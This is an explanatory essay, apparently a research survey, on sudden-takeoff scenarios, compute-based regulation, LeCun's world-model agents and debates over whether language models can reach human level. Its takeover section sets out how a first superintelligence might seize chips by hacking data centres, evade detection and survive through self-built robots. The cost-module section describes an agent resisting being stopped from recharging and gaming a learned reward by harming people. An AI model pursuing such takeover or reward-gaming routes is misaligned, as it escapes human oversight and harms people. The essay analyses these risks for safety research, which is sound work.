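Some regulations apply only to models trained with more than a set amount of computing. The European Union's AI Act, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. Byrnes's learner would use 1/500 of that amount, and even the commenter's estimate for a human lifetime is only 1/33 of it. Only the upper part of Cannell's range would exceed the threshold.

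Lowering the threshold wouldn't help much. A limit of 10^22 FLOP would cover anyone who could use ten H100s for a couple of weeks, along with a large amount of harmless research. Fixed thresholds also become outdated quickly for ordinary language models. The usual estimate is that the computing needed for a given ability falls about threefold a year, but MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) finds an annual fall of 16- to 60-fold among models from 2023 to 2025. An ability that takes 10^26 FLOP today would take 4 × 10^24 in three years at the threefold rate. At the 16-fold rate, it would take 2 × 10^22, the same as Byrnes's learner.

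Even complete monitoring of large data centres would reveal little about a project that didn't need one. The important work might consist of small experiments that researchers publish openly, and Byrnes thinks regulation of those is so unlikely that it is hardly worth discussing. He also worries that campaigns against language models help the people he fears most, the researchers trying to replace those models. These researchers often describe their work as more controllable or easier to interpret, so campaigners may welcome them as allies.

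The usual warning signs would be missing too. Byrnes compares the early learner to probabilistic programming, a branch of AI that has a few commercial uses and enthusiastic supporters but that most people ignore. A similar problem could arise within a single training run. *Human-like Neural Nets By Catapulting* proposes training very large networks so aggressively that they perform poorly until near the end, in the hope that they will then generalise as people do. If this worked, a lab watching its test scores would have little warning that it was about to succeed.

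A short takeoff also leaves little time for safety work. Many researchers hope that moderately capable AI will help them make its successors safe. Byrnes expects that any brain-like system able to help would find it easier to invent superintelligence, which would need only a few more adjustments, than to solve alignment's conceptual problems. The developers could deliberately slow down only if they had a large lead and kept the algorithm secret, and he thinks this would gain months at best. He therefore advises preparing tests and safety methods now, before the machine exists, and studying the brain as the best available guide to it.

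### Could one system gain decisive power?

Byrnes thinks the first superintelligence could probably overpower all its rivals. Christiano has suggested that safe AI could reduce this danger by using up the opportunities a dangerous AI would exploit, such as poorly secured computers and unclaimed profits. Byrnes answers that a much more capable AI would find opportunities its predecessors had missed. Even if AI improved in three or five steps, he expects at least one step to be large enough for the new AI to defeat all the earlier ones.

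This is hard to reconcile with his claim that tens of thousands of actors could train such a system. If training takes two weeks, a rival who learned the algorithm could have its own superintelligence soon afterwards. The first system would have to act before then, or prevent the algorithm from spreading. Byrnes thinks it could extend an early lead by using it to take over more chips.

The available hardware makes this less certain. At 10^14 FLOP per second for each mind, ten H100s could run about 100 minds at human speed. The xAI cluster mentioned earlier, with a peak of 10^20, could run a million. A system in a basement would start far behind any large company that got the same algorithm, unless it could break into the company's machines. Cannell doubted that an AI could rent enough hardware. He estimated that renting all the world's leading GPUs would cost more than $1 million an hour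 and that only about a tenth would be available. He also said that the owners of the largest systems monitor them closely. Hacking might avoid the cost but would increase the chance of detection. If the algorithm did spread quickly, the owners of large data centres would probably gain the most from it, even though its discovery hadn't required them.

An AI that needs little computing power could also survive more easily without people. Byrnes describes an AI with one server, a solar panel and a remotely operated robot. The AI uses the robot to build a second one from old car parts, then a third and a fourth. He accepts that the plan would fail if each robot needed 10,000 GPUs to control it. The amount of computing power required therefore affects what a hostile AI could do as well as who could build one.

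### What evidence would count?

The strongest evidence for Byrnes's view would be a small learner that improved much faster with extra computing than current networks do. He notes that transformers and the older networks they replaced already improve at different rates as they grow, and a new algorithm might improve faster than either. It would be especially strong evidence if a group of such learners invented a grammatical language without any human text, much as deaf children in Nicaragua created a sign language. A simulation of the cortex that did useful work would also support his view.

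Several developments would count against a sudden takeoff. Brain-like learners might earn money for years in warehouses or laboratories without approaching human ability. Companies might mix the new algorithm into language models and get steady gains from it. Matching human learning speed might require more computing than the largest language models use, which would support the June 2026 essay. A language model might also found a company and build it to $1 billion in yearly revenue with no human help, a test Byrnes himself chose as one that language models would never pass.

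The absence of any such news is harder to interpret. Cannell counts every year without a sudden takeoff as evidence against one, because smooth progress makes it less likely that a much better design remains undiscovered. But Byrnes expects the algorithm to look unimportant until shortly before takeoff, and he thinks it probably won't arrive before 2030. A lack of news until then would fit his prediction as well as Cannell's.

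## What is a world-model agent, and who is building one?

Yann LeCun has proposed a world-model agent that would simulate the results of possible actions before choosing one. Unlike the obscure research group in Byrnes's scenario, LeCun has done much of his work in public. He published a design in 2022, and he and his colleagues at Meta tested part of it on robots in 2025. In March 2026, his start-up AMI Labs raised $1.03 billion to pursue the design.

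### LeCun's six modules

Like Byrnes, LeCun (2022) starts *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* by asking why people learn to drive much faster than machines do. He answers that a new driver already has a world model, acquired mostly by watching, and has to learn only how a car fits into it.

His design has six modules. Suppose a household robot has to carry a cup of coffee to a table. Its perception module estimates the current state of the room from camera images. The actor proposes actions, and the world model predicts the state each would lead to. The cost module assigns each predicted state a number, with low numbers for good states. A short-term memory stores states and their costs. The configurator adjusts the other modules to the task, for example by making perception track the cup and ignore the wallpaper.

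The cost of a state s has two parts:

C(s) = IC(s) + TC(s).

IC is the intrinsic cost, which the designers fix in advance. It measures immediate trouble, such as damage or a low battery, much as Byrnes's Steering Subsystem does in the brain. TC is the critic, a network that learns to predict future intrinsic costs. A robot rolling away from its charger may have no problem yet, but a trained critic would raise the cost.

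To plan T steps ahead, the agent looks for the actions with the lowest total cost,

F = C(s[1]) + C(s[2]) + … + C(s[T]),

where the world model predicts each state from the previous state and action. Suppose the robot is three metres from the table, with a rug in between. The cost of a state is the distance left in metres, plus 4 if the coffee has spilled.

| Plan | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Total cost |
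|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight across, fast | 1.5 + 4 | 0 + 4 | 0 + 4 | 13.5 |
| Straight across, slowly | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Around the rug | 2.5 | 1.5 | 0 | 4 |

The robot chooses the slow, straight route. It carries out only the first step, then looks at the room again and makes a new plan, so a wrong prediction needn't ruin the whole journey. Control engineers have planned in a similar way since the 1950s, but they wrote the model and the cost function by hand, whereas LeCun's agent would learn the world model and part of the cost. A real robot has too many possible plans to list, so LeCun's agent would calculate how a small change in each action affects the total cost and adjust the plan to reduce it.

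Planning like this is slow, and an agent with one world model can plan only one complex task at a time. LeCun therefore adds a second mode, in which a network learns to reproduce the plans that worked. After crossing the kitchen enough times, the robot could do it without simulating the trip first.

### Predicting less than every pixel

LeCun regards training the world model as the main obstacle to progress in AI. A language model can assign a probability to every possible next token because its vocabulary is finite. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), an interview by the Google executive James Manyika, LeCun explains that nobody knows how to assign a probability to every possible next frame of a video. In a video of a park, the current frame doesn't determine exactly where each leaf will be a second later, so a model that must predict every pixel wastes computation on the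 leaves.

LeCun's alternative is the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. A network called an encoder turns each segment of video into a list of numbers, called its representation. A second network, the predictor, tries to predict the next segment's representation from the current one. The encoder can omit details such as leaves while still representing a cyclist. LeCun compares this with the ideal gas law, which predicts the pressure of a gas without tracking its molecules. If a car is approaching a fork, an additional input can represent the unknown turn, and changing it produces a prediction for each road.

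Because the encoder is free to omit details, it could turn every video into the same list of numbers, such as a row of sevens. The predictor would then always be right, but the model would be useless. Researchers call this collapse. A model that has to reproduce the actual next frame can't collapse this way, because it can't change what it has to match.

One remedy is to also show the networks mismatched segments and penalise the networks for treating them as compatible. LeCun argues that the number of mismatched examples needed could grow exponentially with the length of the representation, so he prefers to restrict the representations themselves. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022) describes one such method, VICReg, which requires each number in the list to vary by at least a set amount from one input to the next and to be as independent of the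 others as possible. An encoder that always produced a row of sevens would break the first rule. An encoder that measured only brightness and repeated it in every position would break only the second.

### From internet video to a robot arm

The most detailed test of JEPA on robots is V-JEPA 2, which learned from internet video by predicting hidden parts. Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, trained its encoder, which has about a billion parameters, together with a predictor to minimise

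‖P(E(x)) − Ē(y)‖,

which is the difference between the predicted and actual representations of the hidden parts. Here x is the video with parts missing, y is the complete video, E is the encoder and P is the predictor. Ē is a copy of the encoder that changes slowly, because its weights are a running average of E's. Training never adjusts Ē directly, so it can't simply move the targets to an easy answer. This discourages collapse, although a constant answer would still score perfectly under the formula.

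The encoder could then recognise and anticipate movement, but it couldn't predict the effects of a robot's own actions. Assran and colleagues froze it and trained a smaller network on 62 hours of robot-arm recordings. These contained video and the position of the robot's hand, from which the team worked out each movement. They gave the network no information about what the task was or whether the robot had succeeded.

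The researchers set a task by giving the robot a photograph of the desired result. The planner samples possible movements, predicts the representation each would produce, and compares it with the representation of the photograph. It then samples again around the best candidates. In one test it repeated this for ten rounds of 800 samples, which took 16 seconds per movement.

The team tested the system on robot arms in two laboratories that were not in the training recordings, and compared it with Octo, a model that imitates recorded robot movements. Each figure below averages ten attempts in each laboratory.

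| Task | V-JEPA 2 | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
| Move while holding a cup | 75% | 15% |
| Move while holding a box | 75% | 70% |
| Pick up and place a cup | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up and place a box | 65% | 10% |

The robot coped with unfamiliar rooms and objects, which is hard for robots. But the arm was the same type as in the training data, and the researchers tried several camera positions before finding one that worked well. For the pick-and-place tasks, they also supplied photographs of two intermediate stages and switched from one to the next after a fixed number of steps, so people did the longer-term planning. The system can't easily do this planning itself, because its prediction errors accumulate and the number of possible plans grows exponentially with their length.

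Assran and colleagues also compared V-JEPA 2 with Cosmos, a video generator from the chipmaker Nvidia that they had adapted to plan movements. Cosmos took four minutes to choose each movement and failed every attempt to grasp a cup, though it matched V-JEPA 2's 20 per cent success rate at grasping a box in that laboratory. This supports LeCun's argument against predicting pixels, but a team that favoured video generators might have got better results from Cosmos.

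The evidence from 2026 is mixed. *World Models* (2026), a June survey, still presents V-JEPA 2's robot tests as a major result for JEPA. Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) reports that preprints from LeCun's circle in late May supported JEPA's training target but found that current models are still brittle.

### Practising in an imagined world

Google DeepMind's Dreamer programs use their world models mainly for practice. Dreamer learns a skill by reinforcement learning inside its world model and can then act without searching, unlike V-JEPA 2's planner, which searches before every movement.

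Researchers often test such programs on finding diamonds in Minecraft, a game that generates a new world each time. Experienced players take about 20 minutes to find one. The third version of Dreamer, described in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023), was the first program to do it from scratch without human examples or a staged curriculum. It learned from up to 100 million steps of play. A household robot that needed this much trial and error would cause a lot of damage while learning.

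Dreamer 4 got diamonds without playing the real game during training. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) describes how it was trained in three phases. The world model first learned from recorded games, and only a small share of the recordings needed to include the players' keystrokes and mouse movements. The program then learned to imitate the players and to predict which situations earned rewards. Finally, it practised in imagined games that began from moments in the recordings, while a penalty kept its behaviour fairly close to what it had imitated. Dreamer 4 is thus partly an imitator, like a language model and unlike the learner that Byrnes fears.

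During practice, a value network learns to estimate the total future reward, with a reward's weight falling by 0.3 per cent for each further step into the future. A reward 1,000 actions away counts for about 5 per cent of its full value. Getting a diamond takes more than 20,000 actions, so at the start of a game its reward would count for almost nothing. Intermediate tasks with their own rewards are therefore very useful, just as V-JEPA 2 needed intermediate photographs.

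Dreamer 4 outperformed VPT, an earlier OpenAI program that learned from recordings, with a hundredth of the data. Its world model also generates video in real time on a single GPU, so generative models don't have to be as slow as Cosmos. However, getting diamonds for the first time doesn't show that it can get them reliably, and Minecraft's physics is much simpler than a kitchen's.

Google DeepMind's Genie 3 generates video of a scene that changes in response to the user's actions, so it is a world model in the narrower sense that excludes Sora. It isn't an agent, because it doesn't choose actions, but an agent could practise inside it. According to Hafner and colleagues, generators of this kind can produce a wide variety of scenes but still struggle with the exact physics of objects, and they often need many GPUs for one scene. An agent that practised in a scene where dropped cups sometimes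 landed safely might learn to drop real ones.

V-JEPA 2 has handled real objects for a few steps, and Dreamer 4 has acted over thousands of steps in a game. Advanced AI of this kind would have to handle real objects over thousands of steps, and also learn the abstract subjects that language models learn from text.

### Who is building them?

AMI Labs' funding round valued the company at $3.5 billion before the new money, according to Financial Express' *AI godfather Yann LeCun’s AMI Labs raises $1 billion funding*. LeCun is executive chairman, and Michael Rabbat, who co-wrote the V-JEPA 2 paper, is vice-president for world models. The investors include Nvidia, Samsung, Toyota Ventures and Jeff Bezos's investment firm. Meta did not invest but was expected to become a partner, according to The Decoder's *Investors bet $1 billion on Yann LeCun's vision for AI beyond LLMs*. IO+'s *Europe’s $1B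 AI bet* (2026) reports that the company began with about a dozen employees and planned to reach 50 within six months.

A billion dollars is a lot for a dozen people, but it would pay for only a few leading language models. The chief executive, Alexandre LeBrun, has warned investors not to expect a product within three months or revenue within six months, because the project starts with fundamental research.

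Other companies have also raised large sums. World Labs, computer scientist Fei-Fei Li's start-up, raised $1 billion. In June 2026 Amazon joined the investment arms of Nvidia and AMD in a €267 million round for Odyssey, which develops models that simulate the physical world (*Amazon backs AI start-up developing models to simulate physical world*, The Irish Times, 2026). The label may be spreading faster than the technology. LeBrun himself predicted that within six months every company would call itself a world-model company to raise money.

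Google DeepMind is in an unusually strong position because it has Dreamer, Genie, Gemini Robotics and some of the leading language models. If world models became the main route to advanced AI, it could switch to them without starting again. Smaller robotics companies are attracting language-model researchers. Associated Press' *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'* (2026) describes one such researcher, Louis Castricato, who in his eighth year of studying language models began to feel he was reaching a dead end.

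### If robots were scarce instead of text

World-model agents need video paired with actions and their results, ideally from many different places, but this data is scarce. The internet contains an enormous amount of text and plenty of video, but most of the video doesn't record what people were trying to do or which movements they made.

Suppose advanced agents needed a million hours of such recordings. A company with 1,000 robots working 20 hours a day could collect them in 50 days, but a start-up with ten robots would take nearly 14 years. Carmakers, warehouse operators and countries that manufacture robots would have a large advantage. Governments would have more visible things to count than in Byrnes's scenario. Privacy law could also matter more, because some of the best recordings would come from people's homes.

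The need for physical experience also limits the speed of takeoff. A company can run software faster on better chips, but a robot can't make water boil or glue dry any sooner. Practice in an accurate simulation would remove much of this delay, though someone would still have to check the simulation against the real world.

The data shortage may be mild. V-JEPA 2 needed only 62 hours of robot data after training on ordinary video, and Dreamer 4 needed few recordings of actions. If more capable models also need little of this data, owning a large fleet will matter less, and much of the advantage will return to whoever has the best algorithm. More video alone may not be enough, since an 11-fold increase in the number of videos raised the score of one version of V-JEPA 2 by only a point on a set of recognition tests.

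Rules based on computing power might miss such systems. Assran and colleagues estimated that training their largest model at full resolution throughout would take one A100, an Nvidia data-centre GPU, 60 years. They cut this more than eightfold by keeping the longest and sharpest videos for the end of training. The remaining seven years come to about 7 × 10^22 operations at the chip's theoretical peak, less than a hundredth of the European Union's threshold for systemic risk. A far more capable agent would presumably need much more computing power.

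Jobs could also change in a different order. Language models affected programmers and writers early. A world-model agent might be useful in warehouses, factories and care homes while still poor at contract law, so a government that watched only office work would notice its effects late.

### What would give warning?

The clearest sign would be a robot completing a long task in an unfamiliar place without human help at the intermediate stages. Someone might give it one photograph of a tidy kitchen and leave it alone in a stranger's flat for an hour. Long tasks require much greater reliability than short tests do. At V-JEPA 2's 80 per cent success rate with cups, a robot would put away ten in a row only about 11 per cent of the time if failures were independent and it couldn't correct them. It would need to succeed at each step more than 99 per cent of the time to have an even chance of completing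 100 steps.

The robot would also have to plan at several levels. Meta AI gives the example of a cook making crêpes, who can predict long in advance that she will need flour, milk and eggs but not the exact path of her hand. In LeCun's design, a high-level plan would set goals for lower levels, which would work out the movements. A robot that chose its own intermediate goals would be doing what V-JEPA 2's researchers did when they supplied those goals as photographs.

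Other signs would be a model that still worked after someone moved its camera, or that could control a new type of robot after a few minutes of practice. Progress outside robotics would be even more significant. LeCun hopes to apply world models to cells, materials and industrial processes. A model that planned successful experiments in all three would be much closer to general ability than one that could only tidy rooms.

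Outsiders may not see such results promptly. LeCun says unpublished work isn't research, and AMI Labs planned to release its code. But ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026), a summary of a September TechCrunch report, cites AMI Labs as an example.

### Would hard-wired costs keep it under control?

In slides for a July talk, LeCun (2023) called his design "Objective-Driven AI". The case for its safety is that the agent would check every plan against its built-in objectives before acting. Suppose a dog is asleep beside the rug in the earlier example. The designers could add 2 to the cost of any state within half a metre of an animal. The slow, straight route would then have a cost of 5, so the robot would go around the rug, which has a cost of 4. This guardrail would take effect immediately, without retraining.

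LeCun argues in his 2022 paper that specifying an objective is simpler and more robust than programming behaviour, because the agent can adapt when circumstances change. He wants the intrinsic cost to be unchangeable so that the agent doesn't drift into bad behaviour. He suggests the intrinsic cost could make the agent find human company and praise rewarding and human pain unpleasant.

Byrnes (2023) argues in *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* that LeCun has left out the hardest part, because nobody knows how to write an intrinsic cost, or any other reward function, that produces kindness or obedience. Some of the drives LeCun proposes could make an agent less kind or obedient. For example, a robot that dislikes a low battery has a reason to make sure nobody can stop it recharging. Removing that drive wouldn't solve the problem,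 because an agent that wants to design a better solar cell also needs power and resources.

Byrnes then considers how the social drives might work. Developers could pay people to watch video from the robot's cameras and score each frame for human joy, pain and praise. They would train a network to predict the scores, then freeze it inside the intrinsic cost. A powerful agent might then strap people to beds and give them endless heroin, as long as they kept thanking it. It might also discover that films with certain strange textures get excellent scores. The human scorers never saw either situation. A planner that searches widely for low costs is likely to find such errors, and a better planner will find more.

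In the discussion of Byrnes's essay, a reader pointed out that LeCun's cost module receives the agent's abstract representation of the world, not raw video. Byrnes replied that people would then have to score representations they couldn't interpret, and that the representations would keep changing while the cost module stayed the same. Another reader suggested slowing the world model's learning so that it changed little in any five-year period. That might keep the world model and cost module compatible, but it would give up much of the benefit of an agent that learns.

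LeCun's design has two further weaknesses. A JEPA saves effort by discarding details that are hard to predict. If the encoder discards the dog, no cost can penalise the robot for going near it. The other weakness is the configurator, which can change how much each part of the intrinsic cost counts:

IC(s) = u₁IC₁(s) + u₂IC₂(s) + …

The individual terms are fixed, but the configurator sets the weights u₁, u₂ and so on for each task. If it reduced the penalty for approaching the dog from 2 to 0.5, the slow route's total penalty would be 3.5 and the robot would take it. Designers could lock the most important weights, but Meta AI's account leaves open how to build or train the configurator.

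V-JEPA 2's robot tests don't settle the dispute, because its planner chose actions only to match a photograph and had no intrinsic cost of the kind LeCun proposes.

LeCun responds to worries about control by saying that people will continue to direct AI. In his interview with Manyika, he compares future systems to research assistants and says that even if they solve problems better than we do, "we will still be their boss". He also dismisses the idea that ten people working in secret could build human-level AI, because the problem needs the whole scientific community. If he is right, designers would probably find many faults in the cost functions of weaker systems before a dangerous one existed, and could correct them gradually.

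This is a reasonable answer to fears of a sudden takeoff, but designers would still not know what to write in the cost module. Research assistants follow directions partly because they want a degree, a salary or their supervisor's respect, and an AI would have such motives only if its designers managed to build them in. Byrnes therefore wants researchers to solve the intrinsic cost problem before they develop the rest of the design.

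## Are language models an off-ramp?

LeCun's case for world models depends partly on his prediction that language models will never reach human-level intelligence. He has compared language models to a motorway exit since at least 4 February 2023, when he opened a Twitter thread with *On the highway towards Human-Level AI, Large Language Model is an off-ramp*. Other critics have since used the phrase, and it now covers several claims that need different evidence.

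### Three claims in one phrase

The thread was about models that predict the next word "auto-regressively & reactively", choosing each word based on the words before it without working out where the text should end up. LeCun added that pre-trained transformers were "clearly a component of the solution", inside a system that could also reason, plan and learn how the world works. That description conflicts with the off-ramp metaphor, which implies that language models lead away from the goal.

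Calling language models an "off-ramp" can mean three things. The ceiling claim is that language models will stop short of human level, however much developers scale them. The component claim is that human-level AI will include something like a language model but will need other parts for abilities such as planning. The diversion claim is that language models draw talent and money away from research that would lead to human-level AI. The diversion claim could be true even if language models reached human level, because another route might have got there sooner.

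LeCun holds all three. In October 2023 he wrote that the weak reasoning and planning of language models "will not be fixed by making them bigger" (LeCun 2023). The Next Web (2024) quotes him calling them "an off-ramp, a distraction, a dead end". VentureBeat's *AI pioneer LeCun to next-gen AI builders* reports that he also told young developers to work on something else, because large companies already controlled the field. His forecast hadn't changed by April 2026. Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026) reports him saying that an industry with hundreds of billions of dollars invested was counting on language models to reach human-level intelligence, which he called "complete BS". In *AI for the Real World*, he conceded to Gamble, an investor in AMI Labs, that language models work well for coding and mathematics, where manipulating symbols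 is much of the reasoning.

Richard Sutton, who won the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, was initially harsher. In September 2025 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Richard Sutton*, that language models were the wrong place to start, which goes further than the component claim allows. He has since founded a company, Oak Lab, with his former student Khurram Javed. In Sequoia Capital's 2026 interview *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, he calls language models "an amazing scientific breakthrough" and puts the fluent use of language at "20 percent or a quarter of intelligence". His tone has softened, but his plans have changed less. Javed says their methods can't simply be added to an existing model, because the network has to learn how to learn from the beginning.

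François Chollet, who designed the ARC puzzles to test how well machines handle unfamiliar problems, has changed his mind the most. In June 2024 he told Patel, in *Francois Chollet, Mike Knoop*, that language models were an off-ramp on the path to artificial general intelligence (AGI) and had "sucked the oxygen out of the room". He thought they supplied a useful memory but not intelligence, which he defines as the ability to master new problems quickly from little data. Six months later OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7 per cent on the first set of puzzles, ARC-AGI-1, compared with GPT-4o's 5 per cent. Willison (2024) quotes Chollet as saying that o3 showed an ability to adapt to new tasks "never seen before in the GPT-family models". He still doubts that pre-training alone is enough. The abstract of a talk by Chollet (2025), in *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence*, states that large-scale pre-training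 "has plateaued on true generalization".

### Do small errors ruin long answers?

LeCun's best-known technical argument is that mistakes accumulate. Suppose a model has a probability e of making a fatal mistake at each token, and that the mistakes are independent. The probability that an answer of n tokens contains no mistake is

(1 − e)^n.

If e is 0.001, a 2,000-token answer has a 13.5 per cent chance of being right, and a 10,000-token answer has about a one in 22,000 chance. A more accurate model would do better, but it would still almost certainly fail at a long enough task.

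The formula treats every mistake as permanent. Patel pointed out to Sutton that a model working on a mathematics problem will sometimes write that its approach is wrong and start again. If it catches and repairs a fraction c of its mistakes, the probability of success becomes

(1 − e(1 − c))^n.

With c at 95 per cent, the 2,000-token answer succeeds 90 per cent of the time and the 10,000-token answer 61 per cent. A developer can also generate many answers and have a second network choose the best one. LeCun accepts that this works, but writes in his work with Manyika that such systems are "no longer pure LLMs".

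Tests of software work suggest that error correction has weakened the argument but not refuted it. ASCII.jp's *OpenAI「GPT-6 Astra」驚異の進化 “未知に挑む力”人間超える*, a Japanese news report, gives scores on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which covers software development and similar work. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI announced in September 2026, scored 57.9 per cent, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored 37.3 per cent. If a typical task took 200 steps, these scores would correspond to uncorrected errors in about 0.27 and 0.49 per cent of steps. A modest fall in the error rate can therefore let a model complete many more long tasks, although Astra still failed more than four in ten of the benchmark's tasks.

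OpenAI has also described a much longer piece of work. Alberto's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* recounts that the company said GPT-5.6 Sol had "autonomously post-trained" a smaller model, GPT-5.6 Luna. OpenAI was describing its own product, but if the description is accurate, Sol kept a large engineering project on course.

Correction works best where mistakes are easy to find and undo. The compounding argument is therefore stronger for physical work, where a robot can't undo dropping a cup, than for software, where a program that fails its tests can be rewritten. The argument also applies to LeCun's own approach, since V-JEPA 2 planned poorly over long horizons partly because its prediction errors accumulated.

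### A child's eyes and the world's text

LeCun's second argument compares the data that a child and a language model receive. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. Each eye has roughly a million nerve fibres, and each fibre carries about one byte a second, so the total is

16,000 × 3,600 × 2,000,000 ≈ 1.2 × 10^14 bytes.

The text used to pre-train a large model also comes to about 10^14 bytes, which LeCun says would take a person 400,000 years to read. He concludes that nobody will reach human-level AI by training on text alone.

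In only four years, a child receives about as much data as a language model is trained on, but of a different kind. The comparison therefore doesn't show that language models are short of data. Whether the difference in kind matters depends on what the bytes contain. A child who stares at a blank wall for an hour receives 7 gigabytes through the optic nerves and learns almost nothing. LeCun's own architecture is supposed to discard most of what a camera records. People born blind grow up about as intelligent as anyone else, as Byrnes pointed out in the dispute over learning speed, so most of those 10^14 bytes can't be essential.

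Blind children still move, touch things and find out what happens when they push them, which a model can't do by reading. This is a better argument for LeCun's position than the number of bytes. Leading developers already add images and video to the training data, but recordings of what a body did and felt remain scarce.

Robotics provides the best evidence for this. Gamble describes two limits on the vision-language-action models that control some current robots. The best training data comes from people who steer robots by remote control, so a company can collect only as much as its robots and operators have time for. Skills also tend not to transfer well between robot bodies, and a model trained on one arm usually needs a lot of adaptation before it can control another. Some companies now record people instead. Generalist, a robotics start-up, has trained on about 500,000 hours of data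 from devices that people wear during everyday tasks. If that is enough, companies will be able to buy the experience their models lack.

### Can they predict what their actions will do?

Sutton's main complaint is that a language model learns what a person would say, not what would happen. In his view, copying people who have a model of the world is different from having one. Patel replied that predicting so much human text must require a model of the world, and that anyone can ask a language model what will happen next and get an answer. Sutton agreed that it would answer, but said it wouldn't be surprised if the answer proved wrong, because nothing in it would change.

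LeCun is more concerned with planning. He told Gamble that language models are "completely incapable" of predicting the consequences of their actions. He thinks that real reasoning is a search through an internal simulation, and that the written reasoning that models produce before they answer is only a very inefficient way of approximating it.

ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark released in 2026, tests these abilities fairly directly. It consists of small games without instructions. The player has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and then plan a way to win. In 2024 Chollet told Patel that he would change his mind about language models if he saw many cases of a model adapting on the spot to something truly new. When the best models were still scoring below 1 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, he said that any rapid improvement would be real progress towards AGI, according to Semafor's *AI research foundation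 releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*.

The improvement took about five months. The table combines scores from Alberto, ASCII.jp and *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, an analysis by ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark.

| System | Score on ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.43% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra, Standard harness | 62.7% |
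| GPT-6 Astra, Provider Adapter harness | 99.9% |

Astra's two scores differ because the surrounding code handled its memory differently. The Standard harness, which ARC Prize uses for every company's models, lets a model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter also preserves Astra's internal reasoning from one step to the next. *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) attributes the near-perfect result to this extra code. The Standard score is the right one for comparing models, and it is below the 90 per cent or more that Alberto gives for humans. But a critic who says that no system built on a language model can learn an unfamiliar game has to explain both scores.

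Astra also seems to have planned its moves. ASCII.jp reports that Astra completed 96 per cent of the levels in fewer actions than the median human player, and that it used about half as many actions on average. A player who tried moves at random would need far more actions than a human. ARC Prize revised five of its metrics after the launch, according to Constantin, so the figures may not be final.

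*Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (Marcus, 2026) reproduces part of ARC Prize's explanation. In one game, Astra wrote down the level it had reached, the orientation of a hub, the lengths of the mechanisms and what each control did. It could use these notes to predict the result of a move, so they served as a world model in the narrow sense. Gary Marcus, a longstanding critic of pure language models, has argued for explicit symbolic models of this kind for nearly a decade. He called the result "extraordinarily vindicating" but added that nobody knows how robust the ability is.

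This is good evidence against the claim that systems based on language models can't plan by simulation. It is weaker evidence about grounding. A model that writes down the rules of a small game may still have a poor internal picture of how water spills or cloth folds. A game score can't reveal that picture, so researchers would have to look for it in the network's internal activity. The games are also closed worlds with exact rules, and ARC Prize warns that a perfect score wouldn't prove that AGI had been achieved.

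Another reason for caution, which Chollet gave before any of these results, is that a high score may partly reflect practice if a company trains a model on millions of similar puzzles. Outsiders can't tell how much this matters for Astra because, as Marcus complains, OpenAI has revealed little about how Astra works. A new set of games in a different format would be a useful check.

Mathematics gives a clearer result about a narrower ability. Astra scored 97.6 per cent on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level problems, according to ASCII.jp. In 2024 Chollet argued that models solved school mathematics by recalling a stored method and plugging in new numbers. He accepted this as one kind of reasoning, but thought the harder kind was assembling a new method for an unfamiliar problem. Stored methods are a much less plausible explanation for success on research problems.

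The result weakens LeCun's and Sutton's arguments less than it might seem to. LeCun now makes an exception for mathematics, although his 2023 post about weak reasoning made none. Sutton told Patel that mathematics is closer to ordinary planning because its rules are known in advance, whereas a machine has to learn the rules of the physical world from experience. Nearly perfect scores in mathematics are therefore consistent with robots still being unable to do physical tasks such as loading a dishwasher.

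### What about learning after training?

Sutton finds it odd that anyone expects lasting expertise from a language model, since its weights normally stay fixed after release. Javed gives the example of people who lose proprioception, the sense of where their limbs are. At first they can't walk, but over two or three years many learn to do it by watching their feet, as their brains replace a way of walking that had worked for decades.

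Language models can adapt within a task using what is in their context window. Astra learned the rules of each game this way, or with the help of notes. But notes may be a poor substitute for practice, just as a violin student can write down everything the teacher says and still play badly the next day.

Developers could also keep changing the weights, but adjusting all of them to fit one new example damages what the network learned before, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. The programming company Cursor avoids this by collecting data from many users and updating its code-completion model in one large batch. Javed accepts that this is a kind of continual learning, but objects that a customer who wants to teach the model something specific has to compete with thousands of other users.

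Sutton says forgetting is "totally curable". His remedy is to give every weight its own learning rate, so that most weights barely move when a new example arrives, and to keep adding new units with random weights, because a network gradually loses the variety it started with. Continual backpropagation, an algorithm that adds units in this way, appeared in *Nature*, but Oak Lab has not yet shown that the combination works in a system as broad as a language model.

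None of the scores from 2026 refutes this criticism, because an ARC game has a limited number of moves and a mathematics problem ends once it is solved. A fair test would be to give a model a job for six months without retraining it, and check whether it made fewer mistakes in the last month than in the first. If good notes and a long context window were enough for it to improve, its fixed weights would matter much less than Sutton thinks.

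### Is a model trained by reward still a language model?

The critics first made many of these arguments about systems that only predicted text. Today's leading models also go through extensive reinforcement learning, which is Sutton's field. He objects that a language model has no goal, because predicting a token doesn't change anything in the world. Patel mentioned models that had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and Sutton agreed that such a model could have the goal of finding a proof. So by his definition, reinforcement learning can give a language model a goal, at least in mathematics.

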